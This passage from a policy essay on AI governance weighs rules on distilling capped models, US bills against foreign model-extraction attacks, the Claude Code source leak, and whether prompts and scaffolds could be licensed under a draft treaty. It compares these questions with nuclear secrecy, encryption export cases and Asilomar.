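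Counting only a share avoids the worst of this, but any share is arbitrary. Under the proportional rule, nobody knows the teacher's total output until it is taken out of service, and a popular teacher adds less to each student's count even though its answers are just as useful for training. If the 1,000 solutions used by Muennighoff and colleagues had 5,000 tokens each, they would add only 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Under the fixed 1% rule, the compute carried over from earlier models shrinks quickly with each generation. A student of the student in the table would count 1% of 1.03 × 10²³, or about 10²¹ FLOP, for its teacher.

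A licence based on the amount of data seems simpler. A developer would need approval to train on more than, say, a billion tokens that it knew came from a capped model, whatever the student's size. This rule would have covered DeepSeek's students, which trained on about 4.3 billion tokens from R1 and an earlier model, but not the experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues. A threshold low enough to cover that experiment would also cover many university projects.

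### The bills in Congress

H.R. 8283 aims instead to stop foreign companies from copying American models. The government would have 180 days to identify foreign entities that carry out extraction attacks or provide the fraudulent accounts used in them. It would publish a list of the attackers, and a committee of agencies would vote on adding offenders to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The president could also freeze their property in the United States.

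Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the bill on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the policy research institute IAPS, calls it a strong framework but criticises it for neither addressing the antitrust problem nor treating extraction as trade secret theft. The bill seems to have stalled since. The Lobby News' undated status page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, lists the committee vote as the latest action, and *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it on 15 November. Unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

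The BLADE Act, a Senate bill with similar penalties, may have a better chance. According to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026), it would require the government to publish a list of foreign distillers and then impose export controls and financial sanctions on them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers have circulated provisions from the Act for possible inclusion in the year-end defence bill.

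The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced on 22 October, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks by foreign entities. It would impose no penalties for distillation. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, points out that NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers of open models. NIST would have 180 days to start consulting companies, but the bill sets no deadline for developing the standards, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The bill is with the House science committee.

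None of these bills would support a global cap. An American company could still distil its own models without limit, and under H.R. 8283 it could also license them to a foreign partner to distil. A regulator could reuse the bill's list of warning signs and its system for sharing information, but would need a new definition of what is illegal.

### Open teachers, web text and competition

Most of these rules do not cover open-weight teacher models. Anyone who downloads the weights can generate data on private computers, where no operator sees the requests or adds a watermark. H.R. 8283 covers only closed models, but the NSA, CISA and FBI list gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published, among the models Moonshot distilled. The student model's developer could still have to declare such data, but inspectors would have no logs to check the declaration against.

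A stronger teacher is also not always necessary. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) report in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* that training on outputs from DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open Chinese model, improved a student's financial reasoning without passing on the teacher's censorship. A student trained on its own outputs reached the same score. The researchers work for a company that sells such models, and the result covers only finance. Where the result holds, a ban on training on other models' outputs would not prevent the gain.

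Model-written text on the public web creates another problem. If models wrote 1% of a 10-trillion-token web collection, that would be 100 billion tokens, ten times as many as the student in the example was deliberately given. For most of them, the developer couldn't tell which model was the source. Liability therefore has to depend on what the developer knew, or on whether it collected the text in order to train on model outputs. The EU's exemption for public data is a simpler solution, but it has the loophole described earlier.

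A ban on distillation could also protect the companies that already have the strongest models. Under a cap, nobody could train a rival from scratch above the limit, so a ban would remove one of the few remaining ways to compete. H.R. 8283 adds to this risk by letting each owner's terms of use help determine what counts as an attack on its model. An owner could permit distillation by its partners while forbidding it to its critics. Owners who complain about distillation are also open to a charge of inconsistency, since writers, artists and media organisations are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission.

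Research would suffer as well. The subliminal learning experiments trained student models on teachers' outputs, and any outside test of whether a distilled model keeps its teacher's safeguards would do the same. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports H.R. 8283 but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, recommended measures, such as sharing intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse, that also help against other threats. She also warned that companies must not use intellectual property concerns as an excuse to withhold information about risks. A regulator could partly meet these objections by exempting small research runs and deciding on larger ones by published criteria, without giving the teacher's owner a veto.

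## Why published prompting and scaffolding know-how is hard to license

A permit can set conditions on a hosted model and on student models trained from it. In principle, a regulator could also require permission to develop or publish better prompts and scaffolds, which get more out of fixed weights. But most proposals for controlling AI rely on chips and weights, and this know-how is unlike either, so it would be hard to license even though the gains from better memory and tools might seem to justify it.

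### Text that anyone can test

Prompts and scaffolds are harder to license than chips or weights because they are small and often public. Very few factories can make AI chips. Scher and colleagues put the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at about 90%, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Weights are easier to copy than chips, but a company can keep them on its own servers. A prompt may be one page of text, and a useful scaffold can be almost as small. Mini SWE Agent has about 200 lines of code, and anyone can download it. Researchers often publish their prompts in full, as Agrawal and colleagues did with the prompts that GEPA found.

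Developing this knowledge takes no special equipment either. Anyone who can pay for access to a model can change a prompt and see whether the results improve. The GEPA searches on GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 for all six benchmarks. People can also rediscover a technique that a regulator has suppressed, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine produced methods that human engineers already used.

Much of the knowledge carries over between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 40 points from a scaffold evolved with its predecessor, and Strands Agents adapted the log from Fox and colleagues' paper to Claude Opus 5, a model the paper had not tested. Outsiders have also matched the large labs. The open-source CodeEvolve equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, and METR's own scaffolds did about as well as Claude Code and Codex.

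Some techniques are harder to transfer. The two memory settings that helped Astra are features of OpenAI's service, and one of them preserves reasoning that customers never see. A customer can copy the idea of condensing an old conversation, but can't take the hidden reasoning to another company's model.

### The Claude Code leak

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. According to *Inside Claude Code*, the company had included a source map, a file that translates the scrambled code in a release back into the original. The map exposed about 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that Anthropic confirmed the leak and blamed human error. The release did not contain any Claude model's weights. An early version of the tool had leaked in a similar way in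 February 2025.

By the time Anthropic removed the files, users had made more than 40,000 copies. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic then sent copyright complaints to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories. Many were legitimate copies of code that Anthropic had published on purpose. Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 copies of it, about 1% of the repositories GitHub had disabled.

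A Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, had meanwhile used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the tool's core in another programming language overnight. The rewrite, Claw-Code, was still online a month later. Jenkins doubts that copyright law can settle its status, because Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code and American copyright requires a human author. Reed Smith's *Clean room coding in the age of AI* points out that trade secret and patent claims don't depend on copyright, so Anthropic might have other grounds to sue, though any lawsuit would take far longer than the copying did.

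None of these accounts measures whether the leak made any model more capable. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak*, a blog post by a company that sells a coding agent, reports that the largest Reddit discussion was about using the design with open models on private computers. That shows people were interested, but it doesn't show whether the design improved those models. METR's comparison suggests the gain would be small.

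Outside developers had also already worked out much of the design. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) identifies the unreleased features as the real news. One let Claude review its last session and apply the lessons in later conversations, and another let it keep working in the background while the user was idle. The leak is therefore better evidence of how fast a scaffold can spread than of how much a secret one is worth.

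### Two readings of Article VIII

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts AI research as well as training. They argue that models improve through both more computation and better algorithms, so if only one is limited, progress can continue through the other. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result about sevenfold, equivalent to two years of ordinary progress. They call research bans controversial and normally a bad idea, but think this one is necessary.

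Article VIII lists four kinds of restricted research:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they significantly raise capabilities or greatly reduce the computation needed;
- methods of training across scattered sites that would avoid monitoring, or that developers design to evade the thresholds;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

Prompts and scaffolds fit none of these descriptions. But the notes on the article say a ban would need to cover all research that might make AIs more capable, including advances in the algorithms used in inference. It is unclear whether those algorithms include scaffolds or only lower-level methods, such as how software picks tokens or searches among answers. The article could be read broadly enough to cover scaffolds, because it says that restricted research "includes" the four kinds, and the treaty's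 technical body may change the categories. However, the draft's separate definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting.

The two readings have very different results:

| Activity | Article's list | Broad reading of the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a better prompt for one's own work | Free | Free, as use and not research |
| Building an agent for one purpose, such as sorting medical records | Free | Free, if it doesn't advance general abilities |
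| Developing a memory system that helps any agent | Free | Restricted |
| Running an automated search for better general scaffolds | Free | Restricted |
| Inventing a better way to train models to use memory | Restricted, if the gain is significant | Restricted |

The technical body would sort restricted research into controlled work, which governments monitor, and banned work, which nobody may do. The draft also forbids helping with banned research, for example by funding, teaching or publishing it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team writes in a post that these duties would still apply to people and companies when they are abroad, and that researchers should know they risk arrest even if they move to a country outside the agreement. If the technical body banned work on general scaffolds, an engineer who shared a better memory system on GitHub could be committing a crime.

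Someone who only downloaded and ran the scaffold would probably break no rule, since running software is neither conducting research nor sharing it. The distinction is less clear for agents that improve their own instructions. An agent using ACE can add to its playbook of instructions while it does ordinary work. The agent's user would then be running a small search for better prompts, perhaps without knowing it, and might break the rule by giving the playbook to a colleague.

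The broad reading would also be much harder to enforce. Article IX relies on interviews with researchers, monitoring of where they work, and auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people do frontier research. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. Many more people could improve a scaffold, because it takes only programming skills and access to a model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of 47 million professional software developers. At 100 interviews a day, inspectors could interview the 5,000 staff in under two months, but would need almost 1,300 years to interview all the developers.

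The draft's inspectors could therefore apply only the narrow reading. But that reading leaves a gap, because the draft's argument about algorithms applies equally to scaffolds. If somebody found a scaffold that improved every existing model as much as the transformer did, the listed categories would not restrict it.

### Nuclear secrets

Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons and the production and use of nuclear material. Information on these topics is "born secret". Goodale (1979) explained in *‘Born Classified’* that the government need only show that the information fits the definition and that the person publishing it has reason to believe it will harm the United States or help a foreign country. The government need not show that it had classified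 the information or that anyone had leaked it.

Like this system, a law on scaffolds could apply to knowledge that private people create and let an agency rule on borderline cases as they arose. But as FAS's *Security Classification of Information* recounts, Congress continued the strict secrecy of the wartime Manhattan Project, so the most important information was already in government hands when the nuclear controls began. Scaffolding knowledge, by contrast, has developed largely in public. The nuclear definition also covers a few subjects that most people never work on, whereas a general scaffold is ordinary office software.

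The government tested the law in 1979, when it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only public sources. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) found that the article contained important concepts he could not find in public sources. He also gave weight to the skill needed to pick out the relevant facts and put them together. On 28 March he ordered the magazine not to publish the article, reasoning that wrongly stopping publication would damage press freedom, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war.

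The order did not keep the secret. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an entry in a university encyclopedia of free speech law, describes how physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published a letter by a private citizen, Charles Hansen. The appeal ended without a ruling on the law, and the magazine ran the article that November. Scher and colleagues note that it remains unsettled whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional.

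Warren's point about synthesis applies well to scaffolds, because each part may be public while the combination is new and useful, as with Land's mixture of models and judges. A government would struggle more to meet his test of harm, which required grave, direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. A scaffold built to attack power grids might meet that test, but a log that helps an agent remember a puzzle game would not.

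The largest difference is that readers can use scaffolding advice much more easily. Warren thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb also takes a large, sophisticated industry and many skilled scientists. Those obstacles remained after newspapers printed the secret. Someone who reads about a better scaffold needs only access to a strong model. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company can still refuse access, so the hosted model becomes the thing to control, as the weapons industry was for the bomb. If the model's weights are open, there is no comparable point of control.

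### Cryptography and the right to publish code

Until 1996, US export rules treated much encryption software as a weapon. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, submitted an encryption program and papers explaining it to the State Department. After he sued, the department clarified that its rules covered the source code and the instructions, but not his academic paper.

Bernstein won in the lower court and again on appeal in 1999. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* reports that two of the three appeal judges considered source code a form of speech. The First Amendment therefore applied, and under it courts apply a strong presumption against rules that require permission before speech. According to the Internet Library, an online collection of court decisions, the dissenting judge saw source code mainly as a tool for operating a computer.

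The appeal ruling is weak authority because the court withdrew it later that year, according to Fandom's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Its reasoning still suits prompts better than it suited encryption code, because prompts are written in ordinary language and many would make sense as advice to a human colleague. The dissent's argument is stronger for scaffold code, which exists to run a model and its tools. A court might therefore protect a published prompt but allow some control of the software that uses it.

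That distinction has lost much of its practical value. In the 1990s, turning a paper on encryption into a reliable program took skilled work. Now a coding agent can do much of this work. Jin's overnight rewrite started from existing code, but a current agent could probably rebuild a 200-line scaffold from a detailed description. To keep the software from spreading, a government would also have to restrict papers that describe it. The export rules covered Bernstein's instructions and code, but not his academic paper.

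These rulings bind only American authorities. Other countries could adopt stricter rules, but the draft treaty depends on the United States and China acting together, so an American court could still create a large gap in the treaty.

### Rules that researchers set for themselves

Scientists have sometimes restricted their own work. Scher and colleagues cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, which led to voluntary guidelines on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources). The guidelines prohibited especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms or DNA with toxin genes, but allowed other work to continue.

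AI researchers could copy this approach by restricting publication only for named dangerous uses. They might agree not to publish complete scaffolds for breaking into industrial control systems or planning work on pathogens, but continue to publish general memory systems and coding agents. However, a general coding agent can also write attack software, so withholding the specialised version may only delay a determined user.

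Voluntary rules also work better on some groups than others. Academic researchers may care about a conference's approval or a public grant, but a company that sells coding agents gains customers by improving its scaffold, and an anonymous programmer has no reputation to protect. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start with publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. That would probably slow academic work on attack scaffolds more than commercial work on general ones.

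### How much control is possible

Partial control could still delay publication. Warren accepted that other countries would eventually build a hydrogen bomb, but thought that a delay could matter. Suppose 1,000 teams work independently, and each has a 1% chance per year of finding and publishing a certain technique. The average wait for the first publication is then 1 / (1,000 × 0.01) years, or about five weeks. A licence that stopped 90% of the teams would extend the wait to a year, and one that stopped 99% would extend it to ten years. Strict rules might therefore usefully delay a technique that only a few expert groups could find. Most prompts and scaffolds have far more possible inventors, and the delay ends as soon as one of them publishes.

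Unpublished company scaffolds are the best candidates for control. A deployment-only permit could require its holder to disclose internal scaffolds confidentially to the regulator and to test the model with them. This would bind a few large companies without restricting what outsiders write. Companies already want to keep this work from competitors, but they don't always succeed. Software that runs on customers' computers is especially exposed, as Anthropic's two leaks in 13 months show. A memory system that runs only on the company's servers, such as OpenAI's, is easier to protect.

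Under a broader rule that required a licence to publish a general scaffold, officials would have to read and judge ordinary technical writing before it appeared. American courts are most reluctant to allow rules of this kind. Officials would also make many mistakes. Anthropic knew exactly which code it wanted to remove, and its first request still took down thousands of repositories that it did not pursue. A regulator would have the harder job of deciding whether new software made models significantly more capable in general.

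Safety research would suffer too, because testers need the best available scaffolds to find out what a model can do. An exemption for licensed testers would help, but it would leave out independent researchers, who often find techniques that official testers have missed. Many of these researchers also build agents that check other agents' work, and a rule against general scaffolds could easily cover those agents.

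Open publication also helps the regulator, because the event-based test described earlier works only if the regulator hears about notable new scaffolds. If publishing a scaffold were illegal, the regulator might first learn of it from an attack. Attackers read the same papers, which is a good reason to share a complete scaffold that automates attacks on hospitals or power grids only with defenders. But requiring a licence for general prompts, memory systems and agent loops would do more harm than good. Conditions on the companies that run the strongest models restrict how people use such techniques while leaving everyone free to describe them.
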